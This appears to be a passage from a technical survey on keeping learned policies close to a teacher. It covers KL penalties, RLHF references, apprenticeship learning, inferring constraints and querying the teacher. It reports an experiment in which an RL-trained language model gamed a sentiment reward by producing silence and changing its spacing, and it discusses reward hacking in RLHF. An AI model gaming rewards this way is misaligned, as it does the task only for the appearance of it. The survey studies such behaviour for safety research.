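The bound also depends on the size of Δ, which includes the bits needed to describe the event, the reward and the target level of reward, as well as the code for a planning procedure. If these came to only 1,000 bits, the bound would be about 690 nats, which would not show that a limit of 10 fails. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a tight enough limit would work, but it shows that a loose limit can't be relied on just because the imitator has seen a lot of data.

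Replacing the KL divergence with total variation distance, an alternative that Cohen and colleagues considered, would not help. Total variation distance compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same outcomes. Under a limit on this distance, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the teacher. Cohen and colleagues prefer to keep the KL limit and use an imitator that asks the teacher for help when it is unsure.

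### An experiment with a language model

Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model from 2023. The version they used had learned only to predict text, so it served as an imitation of the people who wrote that text. The learner wrote a schoolteacher's lines in a conversation with a student, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A separate program scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

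The experimenters first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but it failed. Once the learner found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer constrained it, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the learner never started learning. So they built a policy with a fixed KL allowance for the whole conversation, of 10 or 20 nats. They trained three learners with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it collected much less reward.

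With an allowance of 20 nats, the learner playing the schoolteacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, so mutual silence produced a steady reward. The learner also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used much of its allowance in the first few turns. Once the silence was established, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the allowance. With 10 nats, the learner also moved towards silence but couldn't make every reply empty.

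GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of conversations. It preferred the original Mixtral to the 20-nat learner in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat learner in 84.7%. It preferred the 10-nat learner to the 20-nat one in 82.3%, so the tighter limit did reduce the damage. When the experimenters doubled the conversation length without raising the limit on total divergence, empty replies became more frequent at 20 nats and stayed about as frequent at 10. The divergence per token had fallen, but once the learner had used the divergence needed to switch its behavior, it had more time to exploit the switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

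An allowance of 10 nats lets the learner always produce a pattern that occurs in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real schoolteachers answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even that often, though they didn't measure this. If they are right, the learner was further from real people than from Mixtral. They also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test one step in the theory, that the policies with the highest reward tend to be simple, because silence was simple for reasons other than maximising the reward.

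Readers raised a different objection in the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. One wrote that the plan works only until somebody wants an AI to do something people can't do, and another that a person might happily reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps no person would have taken. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They expect a reliable KL limit to allow performance somewhat above the human level, but not the best performance possible.

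### Whether language models still use the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive model. Published training methods have since diverged. The penalty remains typical in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In RLHF, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reference model, which the penalty keeps the language model close to, is often an earlier version of the same model, taken after training on example answers.

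Some developers have weakened or dropped the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open language model, calls removing it common practice and reports that this led neither to unstable training nor to over-optimisation, in which the model exploits errors in the reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject, because a weak penalty or none could give better results in mathematics. A program can check many mathematical answers directly, so the reward probably has fewer errors to exploit. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) mentions two other arguments for dropping the penalty, that it restricts exploration and that it takes up memory.

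*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the divergence differently, to combine expert models into one. Its developers first train more than ten experts with reinforcement learning, each for its own subject. The final model then writes its own text and learns to reduce its divergence from the relevant expert, with the final model as the first argument of the divergence. As in DAgger, the learner gets answers from its teacher, here the expert, in states it reaches itself. But the experts were optimised for rewards, so staying close to them does not separately protect against errors in those rewards.

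Recent results suggest that the penalty only delays the damage from a faulty reward. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), models rewarded for being certain of their answers gave shorter and less varied ones, and a KL penalty slowed this collapse without preventing it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a wrong reward can do without correcting the reward.

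Some developers now update the reference during training. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) argues that a fixed reference forces a trade-off between stable training and high reward. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) periodically replaces the reference with the current policy, so that each change is gradual. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), resetting the reference gave better results than either a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time.

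Replacing the reference policy with the newly trained one may well improve training, but it gives up the guarantee that the policy stays close to the original teacher. With a limit of 1 nat on the KL divergence, the probability of a crash can rise from one in a million under the teacher to 9.5%. If the developer then makes that policy the new reference and allows another nat, the probability can rise to 68%.

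The penalty also discourages a learner from adding new behaviors more than from dropping the teacher's. *ARMOR* (2026) found that a stronger penalty sharply reduced the divergence with the learner first but reduced it much less with the reference first. If a driving teacher makes an extra mirror check on half of all drives, a learner that drops the habit entirely adds only ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, to the divergence with the learner first.

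### Faster learning from demonstrations

The case for staying close to an imitation of the teacher is much stronger when the reward is correct. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* analyses a method that first clones the teacher, then lets the learner improve by acting and collecting rewards, with a penalty of λ times the learner's divergence from the clone.

The main guarantee follows from comparing the learner with the teacher. The learner could have chosen the teacher's own policy, whose penalised score is its value minus λ × KL(teacher‖clone). If the learner finds a policy whose penalised score is within e of the best possible, that score is at least the teacher's minus e. The penalty can only lower a score, so the learner's actual value is at least the teacher's value minus λ × KL(teacher‖clone) minus e. This divergence has the teacher first, which is the direction that cloning controls. The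 imitation's excess open-mindedness, which Cohen and colleagues identify as a danger, does not weaken this bound.

Staying close to the teacher can greatly reduce trial and error. Without demonstrations, a learner needs a number of trial runs proportional to 1/ε² to come within ε of the best policy. With N demonstrations from a nearly optimal teacher, the proved bound on that number is proportional to 1/(Nε²), so ten times as many demonstrations reduce the bound to about a tenth. Both rates omit logarithmic factors and factors for the size of the problem. The result covers MDPs with finitely many states, and larger ones whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

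The same rate holds for a simplified form of RLHF, in which the learner estimates the reward from people's comparisons of the clone's runs. This requires enough demonstrations and comparisons, and people's choices must depend on the true total reward as the model assumes. But if the teacher is deterministic, that many demonstrations already make the clone nearly as good as the theorem guarantees, and the additional training doesn't improve the bound.

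With fewer trial runs, the learner has fewer chances to crash, but the method doesn't make those runs safe. At one step in some of them, the algorithm deliberately takes the action whose value estimate is least certain. The guarantee also covers only what the reward measures, so a learner that drives across the playground can still meet the bound if the reward doesn't account for the playground.

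## Inferring what the teacher avoids and planning for the worst case

A teacher's demonstrations contain some information that a written reward leaves out. For example, a teacher might take a slower route to avoid a playground. A learner can use such choices as evidence of what matters to the teacher when planning in places where the teacher has never driven.

Suppose the direct road past the playground takes 5 minutes, the detour takes 8, and each minute lowers the reward by 0.1. The detour then lowers the teacher's reward by an extra 0.3, so if the teacher chose well, the penalty for passing the playground must be at least 0.3. It could be larger, since the teacher would also have taken the detour if the penalty were 0.4 or 0.9. Some methods make the learner match the teacher under every possible reward, so that it never needs the true penalty. Others plan for the worst penalty that fits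 the demonstrations, or look for an explicit rule such as "keep off this road".

### Matching the teacher whatever the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out a reward from behaviour. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) found a way to use it without identifying the right reward. They assume that the reward in state s is a weighted sum of known features, w·φ(s). φ(s) is a list of k numbers describing the state, such as which lane a car is in and whether it has just hit something, and w is the list of unknown weights.

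Every policy π then has a feature vector, the expected discounted total of each feature over a run:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

A policy's value is w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature vector have the same value under any weights. If the vectors are at most ε apart and the weights' absolute values sum to at most 1, the values differ by at most ε. A learner that matches the teacher's features therefore does about as well as the teacher under the teacher's own weights, whatever they are.

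The algorithm estimates the teacher's feature vector from the demonstrations, starts with an arbitrary policy, and then works in rounds:

1. It finds the weights under which the teacher outscores all the learner's policies so far by the largest margin.
2. It computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection.
3. It stops when the margin is at most ε, and mixes the collected policies so that their average features match the teacher's. The learner picks one of them at random at the start of each run.

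For confidence 1 − δ, the proof requires 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ) demonstrations. With k = 15 features, 95% confidence and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, that is about 19,000. In practice, Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer. One of them drove in a highway simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the learner picked up each style from that single drive.

One of the styles, "nasty", meant hitting as many cars as possible. The learner copied that too, and the weights behind its policy rewarded collisions, whereas those for the careful style penalised them. A learner that matches its teacher on every possible reward also matches it on rewards that nobody should want.

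Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, objected that a learner with this guarantee does almost as well as the teacher but also almost as badly. They turned the problem into a game. The learner chooses a policy, and an opponent then chooses the weights that make the learner look worst beside the teacher. The learner therefore looks for the policy that maximises

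min over w of [w·μ(π) − w·μ_E],

where μ_E is the teacher's feature vector. The designer has to know the sign of each feature, so that more of it is never worse. The weights are then zero or positive, and they add up to 1.

Under these rules, the opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner does worst relative to the teacher. Suppose the features are distance from other cars and smoothness, and the teacher scores 5 on both. A policy that scores 6 and 7 beats the teacher by at least 1 under any weights, so the learner will prefer it to a copy of the teacher. If no such policy exists, the learner can still match the teacher and score 0 in the game. Syed and Schapire's method also needs fewer rounds, growing with ln k instead of k ln k. It can run without a teacher too, because dropping the term w·μ_E leaves a learner that maximises its own worst-case score.

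### The worst reward that fits the demonstrations

Huang and colleagues keep the opponent but restrict it to rewards that the demonstrations leave open. They assume that the teacher is nearly optimal, within ε of the best possible value under the true weights. A list of weights w is consistent with the demonstrations if

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) − ε for every policy π.

Each weight also lies between −1 and 1. The learner chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over all weights consistent with the teacher's behaviour. It uses that behaviour only to rule out reward functions, so its policy need not match the teacher's.

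Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two routes and two basic rewards, w₁ and w₂:

| Route | Value under w₁ | Value under w₂ | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top (the teacher's) | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Apprenticeship learning takes the top route, because the bottom one would fall 10 short of the teacher if w₁ were true. If ε is 25, both rewards are consistent with the teacher's choice, because the teacher's route is the best under w₁ and only 20 short of the best under w₂. Any mixture of the two rewards is also consistent. The learner takes the bottom route because it is worth 90 in every case, while the top one could be worth only 70.

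A smaller tolerance doesn't change the answer here. With ε = 10, the only consistent mixtures are those that give w₁ a share of at least a third. The top route is then guaranteed to be worth only 80, which is still less than 90. The learner's guarantee concerns the worst case, and the true reward may be more favourable. If the true reward is w₁, the learner's caution leaves it 10 worse off than its teacher.

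In the playground example with ε = 0.05, the teacher's detour shows that the weight on passing a playground is at most −0.25. It could be as low as −1, so the learner plans as if it were −1 and accepts a detour of up to ten minutes. The demonstrations don't constrain the weight of a feature the teacher has never been near. That feature is zero in the teacher's vector and in every alternative open to the teacher, so its weight drops out of all the inequalities. The worst value is again −1, so the learner avoids whatever the feature marks.

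Each additional teacher adds more inequalities. The teachers' environments can differ from each other and from the learner's, as long as the same features and weights describe all of them.

### Finding the worst-case policy

There are infinitely many inequalities, one for each policy, but a program can check them all at once for any given w by using an MDP solver, which finds the best policy for a known reward. If the best policy for w beats the teacher by more than ε, then w is inconsistent, and the comparison gives an inequality that w violates. Otherwise, no policy beats the teacher by that much, so w satisfies every inequality.

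The ellipsoid method needs only tests of this kind. It starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, large enough to contain every solution, and tests the centre. If the centre fails, the violated inequality rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the method draws a smaller one around the rest. It repeats this until a centre passes or the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution. Huang and colleagues prove that this finds the exact worst-case policy in polynomial time if the solver is exact and runs in polynomial time. The method is slow, though, because testing whether some policy can produce a given feature vector requires another ellipsoid search inside the first.

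Their faster alternative plays the game repeatedly, using follow-the-perturbed-leader. In each round, the learner adds up the weights the opponent has chosen so far, adds a random amount to each, and computes the best policy for the total. The opponent likewise adds up and perturbs the learner's past feature vectors, then picks the consistent weights that would have hurt the learner most. The random amounts stop either side from being predictable enough to exploit. After T rounds, the learner picks one of its T policies at random and follows it.

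With probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the worst-case value of this policy is within

k²(6 + 4√ln(1/ξ)) / √T

of the best achievable. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. The bound is loose. On a grid with 25 features, the algorithm appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took 55 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer. At 95% confidence, the formula still allows an error of about 470 at that point, on a scale where no weight exceeds 1. A developer would have to rely on the observed convergence, because the theorem promises nothing useful so early. A version of the proof also covers solvers that are only approximately optimal.

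### Unknown terrain and a balancing pole

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where each cell has a terrain type and the learner has to reach a goal. The teacher's demonstrations came from a 10×10 grid with four terrain types. The learner worked on a 50×50 grid where 20% of the cells were a new type, red. For comparison, a second program received the correct weights for the four familiar terrains and a random negative weight for red.

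Over 100 runs, the worst-case learner never entered a red cell, while the other program often crossed them. The worst-case learner also used the familiar terrains in much the same proportions as its teacher. When 10% of moves went in a random direction, it kept further away from red cells but still landed in a few. Every map let the learner reach the goal under every consistent reward, so the results don't show what happens when it can reach the goal only by crossing something unknown.

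The second test was cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The experimenters added a blue zone left of the centre, where the learner lost 2 points per step, and a yellow zone on the right, where it gained 2. One teacher had practised with only the blue zone present, and the other with only the yellow one. With only the first teacher, the learner's caution kept it in a narrow strip between the zones, away from the highest-scoring part of the track. With both teachers, it ranged further right, into the yellow zone.

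These are small tasks, and the designer supplied the features. If the sensors registered red terrain as one of the familiar types, the learner would have no reason to avoid it.

The solver is a more serious obstacle to safety during training. A solver with an accurate model can do all its work without acting in the real world, but Huang and colleagues also allow solvers that learn by trial and error, and used one for cart-pole. Each round calls the solver once for the learner's policy and again for every test of the opponent's weights, some of which may reward exactly what the teacher avoids. A car learning this way on a real road would have to practise driving under all these rewards before it had a safe policy. The method protects only the finished policy, so training would need a separate safeguard.

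### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to rewards that people write down. It treats a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, reliable only in the kind of environment the designer had in mind. The paper assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward that leads to better behaviour in the training environment. The probability of writing weights w̃ when the true weights are w is proportional to exp(β w·φ̃), where φ̃ is the feature vector of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training and β measures the designer's reliability. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible true reward.

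One of their approximations makes the method very similar to learning from a teacher. The program computes how a robot would behave in training under the written reward, then applies inverse reinforcement learning as if it had received β demonstrations of that behaviour.

In a test world called Lavaland, the designer writes a reward for a map of dirt and grass and doesn't think of lava. The robot then works on a map that is 5% lava. The training map had no lava, so any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there, and the robot can't rule any out. It samples possible rewards and plans for the worst case among them. The robot reliably avoided lava with a sensor that identified it, and largely avoided it with only 50 raw sensor readings. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that knew only the familiar terrains, because it sometimes labelled lava as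 the target.

Huang and colleagues note that their method needs no probabilities over rewards. They also consider it less pessimistic, because one reward has to apply to the whole policy, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the worst-case reward change from step to step. Suppose one possible reward penalizes the left-hand road and another penalizes the right-hand one. A robot that assumes the worst case at every step treats both roads as bad, although no single reward penalizes both. In Lavaland this pessimism helped, because a small sample of rewards rarely included one that penalized every unknown terrain at once.

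Both methods avoid good surprises along with bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, and they expect that robots will need to ask the designer further questions.

A less obvious weakness, described in their appendix, is that the result of worst-case planning depends on what the learner compares each reward with. In the two-route example, subtracting the top route's value in each column from every entry in that column gives the top route 0 under both rewards and the bottom route −10 and +20. The top route now has the better worst case, although the roads have not changed. Apprenticeship learning makes the same subtraction when it compares the learner with the teacher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points in Lavaland and found that the features of the robot's behaviour in training worked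 best. They suspect this was because the test maps resembled the training maps.

A designer can choose a reference point without noticing. In the grid experiment, one feature was 1 on red cells and 0 elsewhere. If the designer had instead made it 0 on red cells and 1 elsewhere, it would have been 1 throughout the demonstrations. It would then have added the same amount to every policy there, provided all runs were equally long, so its weight would again be unknown. The worst weight would still be −1, but it would now penalise every step off the red terrain, so the learner would head for the terrain it was supposed to avoid.

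### Why a penalty can't always replace a rule

So far the learner has represented everything the teacher avoids as a negative weight in the reward, but some of those things are better described as limits. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, proved that a learner that turns a limit into a reward can become unsafe.

Suppose a town asks drivers to use a residential shortcut on at most 20% of their trips. A driver in a hurry who follows the rule does best by using it on exactly 20%. A reward without the rule can make this mixture optimal only if it gives both routes equal value, because otherwise the driver would always take the better one. Under that reward, taking the shortcut every time is also optimal, so a learner that uses it can exceed the limit fivefold.

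The penalty doesn't transfer to other tasks either. If the shortcut is worth 5 on an ordinary trip and 10 in an emergency, a penalty of 5 makes the routes equal on the ordinary trip, but it takes a penalty of 10 to do so in the emergency, even though the rule is the same.

These are reasons to infer the rule itself. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) starts from the paths the teacher didn't take. If the teacher chose the lowest-cost path that the rules allow, any path with a lower cost must break some rule. The program generates many such paths and works out which parts of the world could be off limits, given that the teacher's own path is safe. It has to know the cost the teacher was minimising.

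### Forbidden or not worth doing

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) added a way to rank the possible rules. It also assumes a known reward and a teacher who usually but not always chooses well. The probability of a run ξ with total reward R(ξ) is e^R(ξ)/Z if the rules allow it and 0 otherwise, where Z is the sum of e^R over all permitted runs. A new rule removes some runs from Z, which makes the remaining ones more probable. The best rule therefore forbids the runs that a teacher not bound by it would have been most likely to take, without forbidding any run the teacher demonstrated.

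Suppose there are three ways to work. The bridge takes 4 minutes, the main road 6 and a forest track 20, and each minute costs half a point. A teacher who may go anywhere takes the bridge on about 73% of trips, the main road on 27% and the track on 0.02%. The demonstrations show only the main road:

| Assumed rule | Probability of one main-road drive | Probability of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is allowed | 26.9% | 0.0002% |
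| The bridge is forbidden | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| The bridge and the track are forbidden | 100% | 100% |

One drive is weak evidence even about the bridge, because a teacher who was free to use it would still take the main road about a quarter of the time. Ten drives leave little doubt that something is wrong with the bridge, but they give almost no evidence about whether the track is forbidden, because a teacher would avoid it almost as reliably if it were merely slow. Starting from even odds, it would take about 3,300 drives to make a rule against the track 20 times as probable as no rule.

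This doesn't matter while the learner drives to work. If it is later sent to collect timber from the forest, the track becomes the fastest route, and the demonstrations don't show whether the learner may use it.

The table also shows that forbidding everything the teacher didn't do always fits the data best. Scobee and Sastry avoid that result by adding one rule at a time and stopping when the next would improve the fit by less than a set amount. In this example, their method would forbid the bridge and leave the track open. In their own test on a grid, it similarly missed a true rule that banned moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so nobody would have made that move anyway.

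They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. Using earlier recordings of people crossing the empty room, the program correctly inferred that something now stood in the middle. It missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three free squares as forbidden. This method cannot learn a rule if even one demonstration breaks it.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of rewards and rules fit the same demonstrations, so most methods take the reward as given and look for the smallest set of rules that fits. The formula in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this by subtracting a penalty for the number of rules. Preferring few rules is reasonable for explaining behaviour but risky as a safety policy, because whatever the demonstrations leave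 undecided counts as allowed.

### Learning one rule from many tasks

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that many rules apply whatever the task. A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making toast or washing up. A teacher with no reason to visit part of the kitchen during one task may have to go there during another.

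Their method is also a game, between a learner and an opponent. It represents the rule as a cost on states and actions, and the designer supplies a set of candidate costs that must contain the true one. The learner finds the policy with the highest reward whose cost under the current candidate is no higher than the teacher's. The opponent then picks the candidate under which the learner's past policies have the highest cost relative to the teacher's. Once no candidate gives the learner a higher cost than the teacher, the learner's true cost is no higher than the teacher's, because the true cost is one of the candidates. Kim and colleagues use this to prove that, with enough rounds, the learner earns at least the teacher's reward and exceeds the teacher's true cost by an amount that shrinks towards zero. The proof doesn't require the teacher to be optimal or the learner to find the right rule.

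That guarantee covers only the task the teacher demonstrated. The inferred rule may be far too strict for another task, because the opponent gains by assigning a cost to every state the teacher didn't visit. With several tasks, the same cost has to fit all the teachers.

Identifying the rule exactly would take a lot of data. The paper's sufficient condition requires as many distinct teacher policies as there are state-action pairs, and each policy must be optimal and exactly at the limit. A grid of 100 cells with four moves would need 400 policies. Kim and colleagues consider exact identification unrealistic and prove a weaker result. If the tasks are a large enough random sample, the learner will be nearly as safe and successful as the teacher on average over new tasks of the same kind.

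One test of the idea used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but was penalized for doing so, and the learner had to infer the walls' locations from demonstrations of ten routes. From a single route, it inferred extra walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Inferring a separate rule from each route and then combining the ten didn't work either. The learner recovered the maze approximately when a single rule had to fit all ten routes.

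The learner practises under a series of guessed rules, so it can break the true rule until the guesses improve. In a simpler test with a position limit, its policy began in the forbidden region and learned to leave as the inferred boundary moved to the correct position. As with worst-case planning, breaking the rule during learning is harmless in a simulator, where all these experiments took place.

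### Staying within mixtures of safe behaviour

Lindner and colleagues start from the opposite assumption. Their method, CoCoRL, treats as safe only what the teachers have shown to be safe, and it works without knowledge of the teachers' goals. The teachers may have had different destinations and driving styles, provided they all kept to the same limits.

The limits apply to expected total costs, as in a constrained MDP, and each cost is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose one safe teacher averages 4 hard stops and no close approaches to other cars per trip, and another averages no hard stops and 4 close approaches. A learner that follows each teacher on half its trips averages 2 of each. Its expected cost is halfway between theirs, so it is also within the limit, whatever the weights and limit are.

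The same argument applies to every weighted average of the teachers' feature vectors. These averages form the convex hull, which in this example is the triangle with corners at (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0). Any policy whose features fall inside is safe, even if it behaves quite differently from all the teachers. CoCoRL turns the sides of the hull into limits and uses a standard solver for constrained MDPs to find a policy within them.

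Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. For example, a policy with 3 hard stops and 3 close approaches lies outside the triangle. It might be acceptable, but it would break a rule that all three teachers obey and that could be the true one, namely that hard stops and close approaches must not total more than 4.

With this guarantee, the learner takes the safe option in the forest-track problem. If no teacher has used the track, and track use is one of the features, then track use is zero for every policy in the hull, so the learner stays off the track. Likewise, if no teacher ever crashes, no policy in the hull does.

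That last statement assumes exact knowledge of the teachers' feature vectors, and recordings give only estimates. With d features, n limits and k teachers, the proof needs more than

d ln(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ))

runs from each teacher to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that no limit is exceeded by more than ε. For ten features, five limits, 200 teachers, 95% confidence and γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 0.1 takes about 50,000 runs per teacher. A tolerance of 0.001 takes 10,000 times as many. Rare disasters are therefore as hard to rule out here as with cloning.

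Kim and colleagues criticise the method for making the learner replay old behaviour, which could be far from optimal on a new task. Geometry supports this criticism in one important case. When the reward is a weighted sum of the same features, its highest value on the hull is always at a corner, and every corner corresponds to a teacher's policy. In the teachers' environment, the learner can then do no better than use the teacher's policy that best suits the new task. Lindner and colleagues found this on a grid, where a program that stored the teachers' policies and chose the best one did exactly as well as CoCoRL.

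CoCoRL did better than the remembered policies when the environment changed. The teachers acted on a grid where moves sometimes went wrong, and the learner then worked on one where every move succeeded. The remembered policies broke the limits there, while CoCoRL made a new plan and stayed within them. Three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, including one that was given the teachers' rewards, broke the limits in every version of the grid test.

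In a driving simulator, the teachers only turned left or right at a junction, and the learner had to go straight on. CoCoRL drove safely, and with about 200 demonstrations it also drove well. Policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, which also lowered their reward, but ignored speed limits and safe distances. When there were few demonstrations, the solver sometimes found no policy inside the hull, and the car fell back on standing still before the junction, which the designer had to know beforehand was safe.

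The two groups differ in what they ask the designer to assume. Kim and colleagues let the learner go beyond what the teachers did, but they need the rewards of the demonstrated tasks and a set of candidate costs that contains the true one. Lindner and colleagues need neither, but they assume that every demonstration is safe and that the features include everything the limits depend on. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, this second set of assumptions seems easier to check, though the learner may sometimes not move.

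### Recent work on inferred rules

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly relaxes these assumptions or applies inferred rules to robots. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) criticises earlier methods for assuming that all demonstrations come from one type of teacher whose reward is known. Its method sorts the demonstrations into groups, estimates each group's preferences, and infers one set of rules that applies to everyone. If some drivers avoid motorways because they dislike them, the learner needn't conclude that motorways are forbidden, as long as another group uses them.

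*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) combines inferring what the teacher avoids with imitating what the teacher does. The learner stays close to the demonstrations in KL divergence while keeping within the limits that the demonstrations satisfy. In experiments, it handled several kinds of limit at once and teachers who did the same task in different ways.

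*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) first uses the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues to train a classifier that separates the states teachers visit from those that only a reward-seeking learner would enter. It then trains a control barrier function, a function of the state that a controller can use to reject actions leading out of the safe region. The barrier can be no better than the classifier, so if the classifier misclassifies a forbidden state as safe, the robot can still enter it.

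The other recurring problem is the number of demonstrations needed. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reduces it by choosing demonstrations that will clarify the limits that are still uncertain, so the learner does not have to treat everything the teacher has not shown as unsafe. The method uses the mathematical conditions that an optimal path must satisfy where it reaches a limit, and keeps a running estimate of how uncertain the limit is elsewhere. It inferred complex limits for a simulated wheeled vehicle, a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm with seven joints, and needed no examples of unsafe behaviour.

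## Asking the teacher when unsure

A learner that works only from recordings has to guess about anything the teacher didn't show. For example, one of the methods above allows the learner to use a forest track that no teacher had used, while another forbids it. If the teacher is still available when the learner reaches the track, the learner can ask whether it is safe.

The hard part is deciding when to ask. A learner that asks at every step behaves exactly like the teacher but saves the teacher no work. If it asks too seldom, it may enter a trap that it could have avoided by asking once. Theorists therefore look for rules under which regret and the number of queries both grow sublinearly, or more slowly than the number of steps, so that the teacher helps on a shrinking share of steps.

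### Early rules for asking

At first the teacher decided when to help. In *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (Clouse and Utgoff, 1992), a person watched the learner and supplied an action whenever they thought it necessary. *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (Clouse, 1996), a dissertation that later papers date to 1997, let the learner decide instead, and called this "ask for help". According to the survey by García and Fernández, the learner asked when its Q-values were similar. A Q-value estimates the total reward that will follow an action, so similar values gave the learner little basis for choosing.

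That rule detects indecision rather than ignorance. The learner won't ask about two unfamiliar roads if it wrongly rates one far above the other, but it will ask about two familiar roads that it correctly rates as equal.

Other early rules tested directly whether a situation was unfamiliar. In a 1998 method by Hailu and Sommer, a robot stored the situations in which its teacher had helped, and asked again whenever the current one was further than a set distance from all of them. García and Fernández used a similar threshold in their own algorithm, but later objected that a learner that asks only after crossing it may ask too late. In their next version, the probability of following the teacher's advice rose gradually with distance. Chernova and Veloso's learner asked when a classifier had low confidence in its choice of action.

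One later line of work focuses more on efficiency than safety. To speed up learning, Vandenhof (2020) added a "query the teacher" action to the MDP, available in every state at a fixed penalty.

A learner that follows these rules can still fail to ask the one question that mattered, even though the rules seem sensible. Kosoy proved a regret bound for a learner that asks for help in a world with traps, and knew of no earlier one.

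### Doing only what the teacher might do

Kosoy's learner starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes both how the world responds to actions and how likely the teacher is to take each action in each state. At every step the learner either acts or delegates, which means that the teacher acts in its place while it watches. It follows this procedure:

1. At the start of each interval of a fixed length, the learner draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis.
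2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis still on the list. If all of them give the teacher some chance of taking that action here, the learner takes it.
3. If even one of them gives the teacher no chance of taking it, the learner delegates.
4. After each step, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the learner discards its adopted hypothesis partway through an interval, then until the interval ends it takes any action that passes the check, and delegates to the teacher if no action passes.

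The theorem requires the teacher to meet two conditions in every state. The teacher must never take an action that lowers the best achievable long-run value, so it never enters a trap. It must also take some long-run optimal action with probability above ε. Because of the first condition, the check in step 2 tests whether an action is safe. If the true hypothesis is still on the list and gives the teacher a nonzero probability of taking an action, that action can't lead into a trap.

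At the fork with the collapsed bridge, the learner has two hypotheses. Under each, the teacher would never take the road that is best under the other. Neither road passes the check, so the learner delegates the choice to the teacher. The teacher's choice has probability 0 under the false hypothesis, so the learner rules out that hypothesis and never needs to ask there again.

The same reasoning limits the number of questions in general. Suppose the learner delegates because its adopted hypothesis gives the teacher a chance above ε of taking some action, while another hypothesis gives that action probability zero. The learner discards hypotheses whose probability is below η, so both have probability at least η. The teacher's next action is therefore evidence for one over the other, and each question yields, on average, information of at least order ηε. The learner's initial uncertainty is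 ln N, so the expected number of questions is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

A higher threshold η spares the learner from asking about hypotheses that are almost certainly false, but raises the risk that it discards the true hypothesis and loses the guarantee of safety. Averaged over the hypotheses, the probability of discarding the true one is at most η(N − 1), or about 1% for N = 100 hypotheses and η = 0.0001.

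For γ close enough to 1, regret against the best possible policy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is at most a constant times

[N⁶ ln N × (1/ε + A)(t + 1)(1 − γ)]^(1/4),

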